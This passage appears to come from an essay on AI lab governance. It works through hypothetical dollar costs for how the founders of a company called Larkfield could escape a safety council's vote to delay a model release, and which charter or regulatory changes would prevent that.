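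The founders don't need the 80% vote because they can replace two of the members who voted for the delay, at a cost of $50 million. If they had made the promise without a council, breaking it would have cost them $400 million, so the council has made the promise easier to escape.

Larkfield could let the council choose its own members and keep them in office until any open dispute ends. The founders would then redefine the model as a minor update, which would cost them $150 million, still less than breaking a bare promise. If Larkfield also moved the definition into the charter, the founders' cheapest way out would be to ignore the council, at a cost of $2.5 billion, and they would do better to accept the delay.

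In practice these figures would be guesses and would change over time, although it is often easier to see which route is cheapest than to estimate its cost. If a rival's launch raised the cost of the delay to $2.8 billion, the founders would release the model over the council's veto. To prevent that, Larkfield would need stronger cancellation rights for its customers or a regulator who could stop the release. A higher voting threshold would not help, because the founders would not be using a vote.
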